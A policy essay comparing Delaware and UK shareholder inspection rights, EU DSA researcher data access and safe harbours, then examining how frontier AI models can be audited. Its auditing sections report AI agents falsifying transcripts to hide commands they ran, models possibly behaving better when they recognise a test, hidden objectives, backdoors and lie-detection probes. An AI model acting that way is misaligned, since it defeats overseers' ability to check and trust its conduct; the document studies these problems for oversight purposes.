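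A company also cannot get a court order against an incomplete request. In the High Court's *BCNO Ltd v Cooke* (2026), a charity that trains osteopaths had provisionally decided to close its London campus. Iain Cooke, the father of a former student, emailed to ask for the register but gave none of the required details except his name. Within days, the charity went to court, accused him of harassment, and asked for an order that would also cover any future requests. The judge dismissed the claim because, without a valid request, the charity had no duty to comply and the court had no power to intervene. The charity could safely have ignored the email.

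### Mixed and commercial motives

Dr Martin Knight, a former director of two family companies, wanted their registers so that he could tell shareholders about how the companies proposed to value their shares, and revive allegations from the 1990s about directors' pay and benefits. In *Burry & Knight v Knight* (2014), the Court of Appeal accepted that the first purpose was proper. It held that the second was improper because the allegations were too stale to be of any use to shareholders and, on the trial judge's findings, his real aim was to harass people.

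One improper purpose was enough for the court to deny him the registers. But it approved an arrangement under which his solicitors would draft a letter about the valuation and the companies would post it to their shareholders. It also upheld an order letting the companies ignore further requests for a similar purpose.

Delaware's courts, by contrast, have usually held that once a shareholder proves her main purpose is proper, a secondary motive does not defeat her demand. SB 21 expressly requires good faith, which gives companies a new argument against this approach, though a shareholder can dislike a company's directors and still honestly want to know whether they broke the law. The purpose must also be her own. In 2017 the Court of Chancery rejected a demand from a shareholder of the plastics company A. Schulman because his lawyers had in effect chosen the purposes for him.

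A profit motive is harder to judge. Richard Fox-Davies traced people who had forgotten they owned shares, and told them what they owned only after they agreed to pay him. Burberry already had a tracing agent that charged shareholders nothing if they claimed directly from the company. In *Fox-Davies v Burberry* (2017), the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal mainly because his request for the shareholder register did not mention the researchers who would also see it. All three judges also thought his purpose was improper, but they disagreed about why.

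Lord Justice David Richards objected to Fox-Davies using the register to extract a fee from people while hiding from them what he had found in it. Sir Patrick Elias thought a tracing business might reasonably work that way, but Fox-Davies had refused to reveal his charges, so the court could not rule out exploitation. Lord Justice Longmore relied partly on both points, and also on the better terms that Burberry's own agent seemed to offer.

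Sir Patrick's reasoning is probably the most useful for access to AI developers' records. The company had to prove that the purpose was improper, but only Fox-Davies knew what he charged, and his silence counted against him. A person who asked for a developer's safety records could similarly have to reveal who was paying her and how she would store them.

The High Court's *Aviva PLC v Litani LLC* (2025) confirms that a commercial motive is acceptable in itself. Litani, an American firm, wanted to buy shares from some of Aviva's small shareholders at up to 17.5% below the market price and resell them at a profit. Aviva argued that only unwary people would accept. The judge ruled for Litani because its letters would state the market price and nobody had to sell. He said that a court should refuse access only for conduct that has something "genuinely exploitative or unscrupulous" about it. *Access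 to the register of members* (June 2026), guidance from the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, the professional body for company secretaries, now lists offers to buy shares as a proper purpose. It also still lists "offers relating to securities" as improper, which looks like an oversight.

### Who must act, prove and pay

| | Delaware, internal records | Delaware, shareholder list | UK, register of members |
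|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may ask** | Shareholders | Shareholders | Anyone |
| **Who must go to court** | Requester | Requester | Company |
| **First deadline** | Five business days, then she may sue | Five business days, then she may sue | Five working days to comply or apply |
| **Who must prove purpose** | Requester | Company | Company |
| **Evidence of wrongdoing** | Credible basis, if that is what she wants to investigate | None needed for most purposes | None |
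| **Effect of a second, improper motive** | Usually none if the main purpose is proper | Usually none if the main purpose is proper | No access, though the company may have to forward a letter |
| **Company's penalty for wrongful refusal** | Court order, occasionally legal costs | Court order, occasionally legal costs | Fine of £1,000, then £100 a day |
| **Requester's penalty for lying** | Perjury | Perjury | Up to two years in prison |

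The duty to start the case may matter more than the burden of proof. If neither side acts, a Delaware company does not have to hand over its papers, while a British company that has received a valid request commits an offence. Most people with a few shares will not pay lawyers to bring a case, so a developer in Delaware can defeat many demands by not answering them. British law sometimes requires the requester to start the case too. For example, the same purpose test applies to a public company's register of interests, which records who really owns its shares. If the company is not satisfied with the purpose, it may refuse the request, and the requester then has to apply to court.

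The burden of proof should depend on who has the evidence. A requester knows her own purpose, so it seems fair to make her state it and answer questions about it. The company knows far more than she does about whether it did anything wrong, so Delaware requires very little proof of wrongdoing from her. SB 21 abandons this approach for records outside the closed list by placing the heaviest burden of proof on requesters, who have not seen the evidence.

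Neither system is fast if the company contests the request. In *Woods v. Sahara*, the plaintiff sued on 2 March 2020 and the court ruled on 22 July, according to Reed Smith and Snell & Wilmer's *Chancery Court Clarifies Requirements for Section 220 Stockholder Demands for Inspection Rights*. An older case reproduced on FindLaw, *Security First v. U.S. Die Casting*, took almost 13 months from the demand to the order and then went to appeal. The UK's five-day deadline applies only to the company's first response. Litani waited 14 months for a judgment, and Cooke waited more than 11 months for a ruling on an email of a few lines. A law on AI records would also need a deadline for the court.

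The UK also penalises requesters more heavily than company officers. A requester who lies can be imprisoned, but an officer who unlawfully refuses a valid request risks a £1,000 fine. Delaware has no comparable offence for refusal, although its judges can make a company pay the other side's legal costs if it has behaved badly enough. In 2020 the Court of Chancery invited shareholders of the drug company Gilead Sciences to claim their legal costs after the company had repeatedly resisted a well-founded demand. An order to pay costs would probably deter a large developer more than a £1,000 fine.

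### One request under both systems

Rowan, a hypothetical AI developer, releases a model in May. In June a newspaper reports, citing two unnamed employees, that an internal test showed the model could help design a dangerous virus. Hana, a former engineer who still owns 2,000 shares, asks Rowan for the board's minutes and papers on the release, the full logs of the test, and the safety team's chat messages about it. She says she wants to find out whether the directors ignored a known danger and, if they did, to warn the public.

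If Rowan is a Delaware company, Hana has standing unless she signed away her inspection rights when she received her shares. Start-ups sometimes ask employees to do this. Investigating the directors is a proper purpose, and she should explain how a disaster or a lawsuit would affect the value of her shares. The newspaper report is probably a credible basis if it is detailed enough. Her wish to warn the public should not defeat the demand, but Rowan can require her to keep the papers confidential, so she may be unable to tell anyone what she learns.

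She would probably get the minutes and whatever the directors read before approving the release. If the minutes show that the directors saw a one-page summary describing the test as "passed with caveats", she has a good argument that she needs the logs to find out what the caveats were. That might amount to a compelling need, though she would still need clear and convincing evidence. The chat messages would be harder to get, unless Rowan kept no board minutes and the directors made their decision in the chat.

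If Rowan is a British company, Hana's request for safety records fails immediately, because section 116 covers only the register. The standard articles that many British companies adopt also say that shareholders have no right to inspect other records unless the law, the directors or a majority vote of shareholders allows it. Hana could ask for the register so she can write to other shareholders and seek such a vote. Rowan would struggle to stop her, because this is a good-faith challenge to how the company is run. She would get a list of names and addresses, perhaps within a week. But if the founders and a few large investors control most of the votes, she would never see the test.

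Legislators could apply the British procedure to safety records instead of shareholder lists. Rowan would have five working days either to hand over everything Hana had asked for or to go to court, where it would have to prove that her purpose was improper. She might get the logs within a week with no evidence beyond her own statement. A rival posing as a worried shareholder might get them too, because Rowan would have little time to find out who was behind the request. The best arrangement would probably combine the two systems. The developer would have to produce its board papers promptly or go to court, while a person who wanted logs or messages would have to bring the case herself and show a credible basis for suspicion, but not the clear and convincing evidence that SB 21 requires.

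The logs might also contain the model's instructions for making the virus. SB 21 lets a company black out only passages that are not specifically related to the shareholder's purpose, and the instructions are directly related to Hana's purpose because they made the test a failure. Rowan could ask for strict limits on how she used them, but a court would do better to let a qualified expert read the logs and tell her what they showed.

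## Access for researchers the developer did not appoint

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, lets outside researchers see internal data from "very large" platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher has to persuade a national regulator that she is qualified and that her project concerns a risk to society. The regulator then requires the company to give her access. She doesn't need to own shares in the company or have evidence that it did anything wrong.

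### How a researcher gets data under Article 40

The research must help detect or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, or assess whether a company's measures against those risks are adequate. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) groups the risks under democratic processes, fundamental rights, public health and illegal content. A study of how a video app promotes election candidates would qualify, but a study of how to sell more advertising would not. In principle, people anywhere in the world can apply to study these risks, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

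The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, which took effect on 29 October 2025. Each applicant must:

- prove that she belongs to a research organisation, such as a university or a non-profit whose main goal is research;
- declare that she is independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, and disclose its funding;
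- explain why the project needs the data, and for how long;
- show that she can keep the data secure and protect personal information;
- commit to making her results public free of charge.

A researcher applies through an EU website, either to the regulator in her own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's country always makes the decision. For most of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can extend this if it gives reasons.

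If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that states what data the researcher will get and how, and when her access starts and ends. The regulator might tell the platform to send her the files, or require her to work in a secure computing environment that logs her activity. The platform may not restrict her use of standard analytical tools unless the request allows it to. Under Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, the developer sets the conditions for its auditor.

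The platform then has 15 days to ask for an amendment. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a reprint of this part of the DSA, gives the only two grounds: the platform does not have the data, or giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or its protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. A platform that objects must also propose another way of giving access, or other data that would be "appropriate and sufficient" for the purpose. The regulator has 15 days to decide, considering how likely and severe the harm would be and whether the conditions it has already set would prevent it. The delegated act's preamble adds that commercial considerations are not an automatic ground for refusal, though they may justify tighter security.

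The duty to offer an alternative is valuable only if the alternative is good enough. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of whether two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage, treated different groups alike. Anonymising or cutting down the individual records could greatly increase the errors in even this simple measurement. A regulator should therefore ask whether the substitute data can still answer the research question.

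If the platform disagrees with the regulator's decision, it can request mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may decline. Either side can also go to court. According to Mondaq, a platform that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law as soon as it receives the request. If every step took as long as the rules normally allow, the application, amendment and mediation would take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, before any lawsuit.

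### Applications and refusals since October 2025

Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened. They asked for data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. Two of the three had taken part in an official pilot of the procedure. They applied through the Dutch regulator, but the Irish regulator made the decision and refused the application on 19 February 2026.

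*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that a data access application by three researchers failed on five of seven criteria. All three worked full time at Dutch universities, but they had not proved their eligibility because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The regulator also wanted more detail on their independence, their security, their reasons for needing the data, and how they would publish without exposing personal information. For security, they had relied on practices that had satisfied research funders.

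The researchers accepted much of the blame, and concluded that a university's lawyers and security staff should help with an application from the start. They also think that such sensitive data justifies a heavy burden of proof. But the regulator's guidance came too late to help them. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported its publication the day after the refusal. Some of these failures seem to have happened because the system is new, and later applicants should find them easier to avoid.

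Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is only about two for each service the rules then covered. The Commission did not say how many had succeeded, but it met the platforms that day to help launch the first requests for data, so probably few researchers, if any, had received data by then. At least one application seems to have succeeded since. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

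The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the DSA. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The obstruction concerned access to public data, such as posts anyone can read, which researchers can request from a platform without going through a regulator. As of May 2026, the Commission had not mentioned any penalty for refusing a vetted researcher, so nobody knows how firmly it will enforce vetted researchers' stronger right of access.

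### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it was the first AI chatbot to be designated and that about 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function each month. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so in December 2026 a researcher cannot yet use Article 40 to compel it to provide data. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were already covered.

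The designation will also require OpenAI to hire an outside auditor every year. Under Article 37 of the DSA, the company must give this auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. This access resembles the British financial auditor's right to information, but the audit covers compliance with the DSA, not the safety of OpenAI's models in general.

It is uncertain how much access researchers will have to data about ChatGPT. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but often answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators disagree, a researcher might get data on how ChatGPT chooses which news sites to cite, but not on how it responds to a depressed teenager when it doesn't search.

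Even on the broader reading, Article 40 would leave out many concerns about frontier models. "Public security" is one of the systemic risks, so a study of whether ChatGPT helps people plan attacks might qualify. But the DSA concerns risks from services offered in the EU, and the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not offered as a service there. Article 40 also gives access to data and does not mention running tests on a model's weights.

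### What a safe harbour protects

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that people who meet certain conditions will not be punished for what they do. In AI research, it usually means that the developer will not sue a researcher who tests its model in good faith. Under a broader version, the developer also promises not to close her account, but neither version requires it to show her anything.

Researchers need this protection because safety tests often break developers' rules. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent has to ask it, and the developer's monitoring system may not be able to distinguish her from someone who intends to make one. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) describes findings that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest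 research, although suspensions seemed fairly rare. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund after their owners tested whether its image generator copied protected images.

Harrington and Vermeulen compared six developers in August 2024:

| Developer | Rewards for reporting security flaws | Explicit safe harbour for good-faith security research |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Yes | Yes |
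| **Anthropic** | Yes | Yes |
| **Google** | Yes | No |
| **Cohere** | Yes | No |
| **Midjourney** | None reported | No |
| **Inflection** | None reported | No |

Even the two explicit promises were for security research, such as finding a flaw that exposes other users' conversations. It was unclear whether any developer's promise covered safety research, such as finding that a model will help someone make a weapon. Developers often revise these policies, so a researcher should read the current one before relying on it.

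Developers can also make confidentiality a condition of access. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biological safeguards, but participants needed the company's approval and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement protects the public from a working attack, but it also lets OpenAI decide what the public learns about its safeguards.

### What legal risk does to research

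In the United States, the main legal threat to these researchers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation and lets companies sue for losses. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person who may use a database does not violate the Act by using the database for an improper purpose. A researcher who only types forbidden questions into her own account therefore probably breaches only the terms of service, though Harrington and Vermeulen consider the law unclear. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

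Fear of a lawsuit can end a project even if nobody sues. AlgorithmWatch recruited volunteers to install software that recorded what Instagram showed them. It stopped the project in 2021, fearing a lawsuit, after Facebook, Instagram's owner, told it that the work broke the terms of service. Facebook denied having threatened to sue. Zaccour and colleagues cite the project as an audit that corporate pressure stopped completely. If AlgorithmWatch now has vetted access to Google's data, that work has a legal basis that the Instagram project lacked.

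Legal risk also affects the quality of evidence. Researchers can collect their own data about an online service, for instance with automated downloads or fictitious accounts, but companies' terms often ban these methods. The alternative is to use data the company provides. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 35 audit practitioners, who struggled to get high-quality, uncompromised data. A safe harbour would let more auditors collect their own data. Interviews cannot show how many studies legal risk has prevented, though, because people who gave up an idea early are hard to find.

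### A purpose clause for frontier models

A law could combine the DSA's right of access with a safe harbour. It would also take the choice of researchers away from developers, whom Harrington and Vermeulen describe as gatekeepers able to favour research that fits their priorities or threatens them less commercially. In plain words, such a clause might say:

1. A researcher may see a frontier developer's models and records, and question its staff, if her work would help to find, measure or reduce a risk of serious harm to the public, or to check what the developer has said about safety. This includes models that only the developer uses.
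2. She must state who is paying for the work and who will see the material. She must have no commercial interest in the result, and must show that she or a host organisation can keep the material safe.
3. She may see only what the research needs, and may use it for nothing else.
4. A regulator decides within 40 working days and sets the conditions.
5. The developer has 15 days to object, and only because it lacks the material or because access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must offer an alternative that would answer the same question.
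6. She may publish her findings. Only the regulator can make her leave something out, because it would help someone cause harm or would reveal a trade secret.
7. The developer may not sue her or close her account for doing this work. The same protection covers anyone who tests a public model in good faith for the purposes in point 1, and reports dangerous flaws to the developer before publishing them.
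8. Anyone who lies about her purpose or passes the material to others without permission commits an offence.

The biggest departure from the DSA is that researchers would not have to belong to a research organisation. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that the EU definition may exclude groups that combine research with advocacy. These groups may be the most willing to look for failures, but they would find it harder to meet the security condition without a university's support.

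### Three applicants

A university team might suspect that a model's refusals hide an ability to help design viruses, and ask to fine-tune the model and read the developer's own test results. The purpose clearly qualifies, but an ordinary university computer is not secure enough for a frontier model's weights or instructions on making a virus. The regulator should approve the request on condition that the team works in a secure environment. If the developer objects to fine-tuning by outsiders, it could offer to train the model on the team's data itself and let the team test the result. The team would also have to disclose any money or free computing from AI developers. Free computing from a rival developer need not disqualify the team, unless the rival influenced what the team studied.

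The second applicant is a consultancy, hired by a rival developer, that wants the same test results to compare how well different safeguards work. Its stated purpose satisfies the first point of the clause, so a purpose test alone would let it in. The ban on commercial interests would keep it out only if the regulator knew about the payment, so concealing a client must be an offence.

It is less clear whether a consultancy should get access if it recently finished paid work for a competitor and now works for a university. According to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40*, the draft EU rules left national regulators to interpret independence from commercial interests. An AI law should probably set a fixed period, such as 12 months since the last paid work for a competitor. A competitor with a safety concern could still report it to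 the regulator.

Finally, suppose two employees tell a journalist that a developer hid a failed test. She would not qualify for vetted access under the DSA unless she belonged to a research organisation. Under the draft clause, checking a developer's safety claim is an accepted purpose, and she needs the test report but not the model. The regulator could remove any dangerous instructions from the report, let her read it under supervision, and then let her publish what it showed.

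However, the procedure would not suit the journalist well. The developer would learn of the request before she saw the report, and might start looking for her sources. The regulator should not make her name them, since the clause requires no evidence of wrongdoing. Forty working days is also a long time to hold a news story. She might do better to publish what she has and apply afterwards, relying on the safe harbour to test the public model herself.

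### Secrecy and misuse

Developers can fairly object that access would expose their training methods. A ban on copying files does not stop a researcher from remembering an idea and using it at her next job. The requirement to show that the research needs the material partly addresses this objection, because a team studying a model's refusals seldom needs to know how the developer made training cheaper. Anthropic withholds details of model architecture even from METR. A regulator could begin with a similar exclusion and make applicants justify any exception.

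The trade secrets objection is much weaker for failed safety tests. A developer might call the results trade secrets because customers would react badly to them, but embarrassment is not a good reason for secrecy. The EU's approach works well here because the developer's commercial concerns can change how a researcher gets access to the results but do not automatically prevent access.

The risk that researchers will misuse their access is the harder objection to answer. A foreign intelligence service could recruit a respected academic, and checks on her employment and funding might reveal nothing. For material that could help someone build a biological weapon or steal a model's weights, the regulator would need security vetting like that used for government work, and it should sometimes refuse even an honest applicant. When it refuses, it could ask a cleared expert to run the applicant's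 test and report the result.

A safe harbour without vetting could also give attackers an excuse, since someone caught trying to extract weapon instructions could claim to be a researcher. The protection should therefore cover only tests on a researcher's own account, and should end if she fails to report a dangerous flaw, or publishes a working attack before the developer has had a reasonable time to fix it. A developer could still block a suspicious account at once, provided a researcher could get it restored quickly after explaining her work.

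Developers have allowed such tests before. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a public contest in which people tried to make them misbehave. Harrington and Vermeulen report that the organisers used secure laptops and a process for disclosing flaws, and that access was set up so that forbidden prompts did not lead to bans. A contest lasting a few days is easier to supervise than researchers working from home all year, so developers would have more reason to insist on vetting for long projects.

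## Why a model is harder to inspect than a set of accounts

Inspection rights in company law are mainly rights to read records and question people. A financial auditor also does some testing, such as watching a company count its stock. But a ledger has a finite number of entries, so in principle she could check them all, and the figures stay the same however often she looks.

Nobody can tell by reading a model's weights whether it will help someone build a weapon. An auditor has to run the model, and its answer to the same question can differ between runs. A right to "books" or "materials" could therefore give her every document about a model without letting her test it. Delaware's closed list of records that shareholders may inspect includes nothing that would let them run a model.

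### What running a model takes

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one of every thousand replies to a certain kind of request. An auditor who sends 100 such requests has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To cut that chance to 5%, she has to send about 3,000, then do the same for each other kind of request. If the developer limits her to a few hundred queries, she will probably miss the fault even though she has access to the model.

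Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have generous query limits, enough computing power to repeat tests, and technical help from the developer's staff. They also want auditors to be able to test versions without safeguards, to see how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. Customers cannot buy these versions, so only the developer can supply them. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit, which relies heavily on the company's own statements, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit of several months based mainly on direct evidence might cost $1 million or more, and one with continuous access might cost several million a year.

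Evaluators also have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. In one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, and they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period has a drawback too, because a model, unlike a past invoice, can change while the auditor is examining it. If the developer changes the model before release, the auditor is left with results for a version nobody will use.

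Models can also interfere with the evidence about themselves, whereas a ledger can be falsified only by people, such as dishonest managers. In the Hugging Face incident, agents worked out how to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, a possibility that Apollo Research raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception.

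Even a sound test may not reveal much about how a model behaves in other situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research makes this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as tests move from a single model to groups of agents.

A financial auditor who doubts a company's accounts can check them with its bank, but an auditor of a closed model usually has no outsider to ask. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as a regulator called in after an incident, who needs the model holder's cooperation to get any further. Models with published weights are the exception. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples, but finds that competition is making companies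 more restrictive.

### Access, data and computing power in three audits

How much of each resource an auditor needs was largely a matter of opinion until Goyal and colleagues measured it in November 2026. They replaced the human auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, which they trained on examples with known answers and then tested on new ones. They varied three things:

- **Access.** The probe saw only the model's answer, then also its raw score or word probabilities, and then its internal activations, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.
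- **Data.** The probe could learn from more or fewer queries to the model.
- **Computing power.** The probe itself had more or fewer adjustable parameters.

The researchers ran every combination 64 times with different random choices, then drew curves joining the combinations that worked equally well. If a curve joins "deep access, few queries" to "shallow access, many queries", an auditor can substitute one for the other.

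In the first audit, the probe estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. This gap, a common measure of discrimination, runs from 0 to 1. For all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor can calculate the gap from the model's outputs alone.

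In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The study scored the probe by how often it would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. That first layer probably helped because it retains information about the input that later layers lose.

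In the third audit, the probe had to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model misjudged a statement under those instructions but judged it correctly without them. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers scored 0.90, one with 100 transcripts and a single layer scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and that layer scored 0.98.

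| | Discrimination | Manipulated responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models audited** | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models |
| **Queries allowed** | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 to 3,000 transcripts |
| **Probe size (parameters)** | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| **Deeper access** | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Score rises by about 0.19 in all | First layer adds 0.13, others very little |
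| **More queries** | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Help up to about 100 | Add 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them |
| **Larger probe** | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helps | Adds 0.035 at most |

Results varied between the language models behind these averages. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when it had only the reply text, so full access helped much more on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model on which extra data could make up for missing internal layers. A legal minimum based on tests of one model might therefore be wrong for another.

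The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, the model gave a different answer under pressure than it did in neutral conditions, and the probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. Extra access or data sometimes made these results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned quirks in its training examples. An auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of lie she is looking for, so 0.67 may be a better guide than 0.99 to how well such a probe would work in practice.

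The study has other limits. The classifiers in the first two audits took five numbers as input and learned from artificial data, so they are very unlike a frontier model. The language models were larger, but the study tested them on one task with benchmark data. The experiments tested no access deeper than activations, so they did not measure what an auditor gains from changing the weights or from seeing training data or internal documents. A better method might also achieve more with the same resources.

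In the study, "computing power" means the size of the probe, not the total computing cost of an audit. Most of the cost of auditing a frontier model is likely to come from running the model and analysing its outputs. The finding that larger probes helped little with manipulation and lies therefore doesn't justify giving auditors a small budget.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, not just access. They also suggest that a developer unwilling to reveal a model's internals might offer more queries or computing power instead. That trade is sensible for a discrimination audit, but it would be a poor one for an auditor who suspected the developer of tampering with the answers, because the output-only probe did no better than guessing however much data it received.

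In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave teams of human auditors different levels of access to a language model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, and the team limited to an API (a connection for sending queries) did not. This experiment is closer to what auditors do than the probe experiments are, because people had to decide what to look for. But the successful team had both weights and training data, so the comparison does not show which of them made the difference. With one model and few teams, skill or luck could also explain part of the result.

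### Whether black-box access is enough

An influential 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, which lets an auditor only query a model and see its outputs, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A model accepts so many possible inputs that the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. The auditor also cannot test the model separately from the filters around it. If the developer knows the auditor's questions, it can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. When Google lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. The paper called this claim unsubstantiated.

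Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that every auditor should have at least black-box access. It reveals no proprietary code or data, costs less than deeper inspection, and lets auditors use one standard test on different models, including before release. They also argued that its evidence can be "definitively attributed" to the system. They accepted that black-box access is not always enough, since it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But they thought full access to everything behind a model is often unnecessary.

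The two papers' positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues would match the depth of access to the scrutiny required, and Cen and Alur offer a way to work out how much evidence that takes by treating an audit as a statistical test. The test starts from a legal presumption, such as that the model is safe, and the auditor must gather enough evidence to reject it with an acceptable risk of error. This could help a court decide what is "reasonably necessary" under SB 315. If the auditor had to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand with a 5% risk of error, she would need the 3,000 queries calculated earlier, and a developer's offer of 300 would clearly be too few.

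Later evidence, including the auditing game, mostly supports Casper and colleagues in cases where someone has hidden something. Charnock and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which tampering with a model's internals revealed dangerous capabilities that ordinary questioning missed entirely. However, the gain from white-box access is not always large. A 2026 comparison by Avi Parrack and two colleagues found that white-box lie detectors only weakly outperformed black-box ones. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors got nearly all their benefit from a single layer.

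Cen and Alur's minimum has also held up, and Sarah Cen co-authored the new experiments. The discrimination results suggest that seeing the outputs of enough queries can be adequate for questions about outputs. The Hugging Face investigators had less than the minimum because they could not query the main model at all. But the claim about attribution now looks too confident. Black-box results are evidence about the model only if the developer passes on the model's real answers, and the manipulation audit shows that an auditor limited to simple answers may be unable to tell whether the answers are real. Language models give longer answers, which may contain more clues, but auditors should not rely on those clues to catch a developer determined to cheat.

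A statute should therefore guarantee black-box access, with enough queries, to every model in the audit's scope. The auditor should get deeper access when she can name the test that requires it, and some deeper access automatically if she has reason to doubt that the model's answers are genuine.

### What can leak through an auditor

Giving auditors access to a model creates dangers that a financial audit rarely does. A leaked ledger can hurt a company and its investors, but someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards and use it to harm people with no connection to the company.

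Deeper access carries more risk. Even ordinary queries can help an outsider extract training data or train a cheaper imitation of a model. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, according to Charnock and colleagues, and activations might help someone reconstruct some of its weights. An auditor who fine-tunes a model learns how to defeat its safeguards, and that knowledge is dangerous if she stores it carelessly. A malicious evaluator with access to a version that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack.

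Attackers already target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker stole one of its API keys, which work like passwords for using models. A researcher without access to sensitive material had put an agent on a personal cloud server, and a fault disabled the login check without warning. The attacker asked the agent for the key and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally involve heavy use. The developer had donated the credits, so there was also no natural limit on spending.

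In May, METR learned that attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models were probing its public systems and trying to trick its staff. At about the same time, a separate fault exposed a database that was meant to cover only non-sensitive models but included some sensitive outputs. An independent researcher found and reported the fault. METR believes neither incident gave attackers sensitive information, but calls both near-misses. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

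METR, one of the best-established evaluators, sorts its material into four levels, from published results to company secrets such as architecture and release dates, and keeps the two most sensitive levels behind internal barriers. Newer organisations may be easier to break into than METR. A law could use similar levels and require stronger security from an auditor who holds unreleased models than from one who reads a safety policy.

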